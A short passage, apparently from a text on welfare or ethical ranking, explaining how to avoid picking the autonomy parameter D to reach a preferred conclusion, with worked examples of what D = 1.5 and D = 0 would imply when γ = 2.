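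The hardest mistake to detect is choosing D to get the answer you already wanted. Someone who dislikes World B can always find a value of D that ranks it last. Two partial safeguards are to write down D and γ before working out the ranking and to apply the same D to other cases. With γ = 2, someone who sets D at 1.5 should be willing to say that a contented monk whose abbot makes every large decision for him, for life, loses as much as a person whose consumption falls by 60 percent. If they set D at zero instead, they should be willing to hand over their own large decisions permanently for a 1 percent pay rise.
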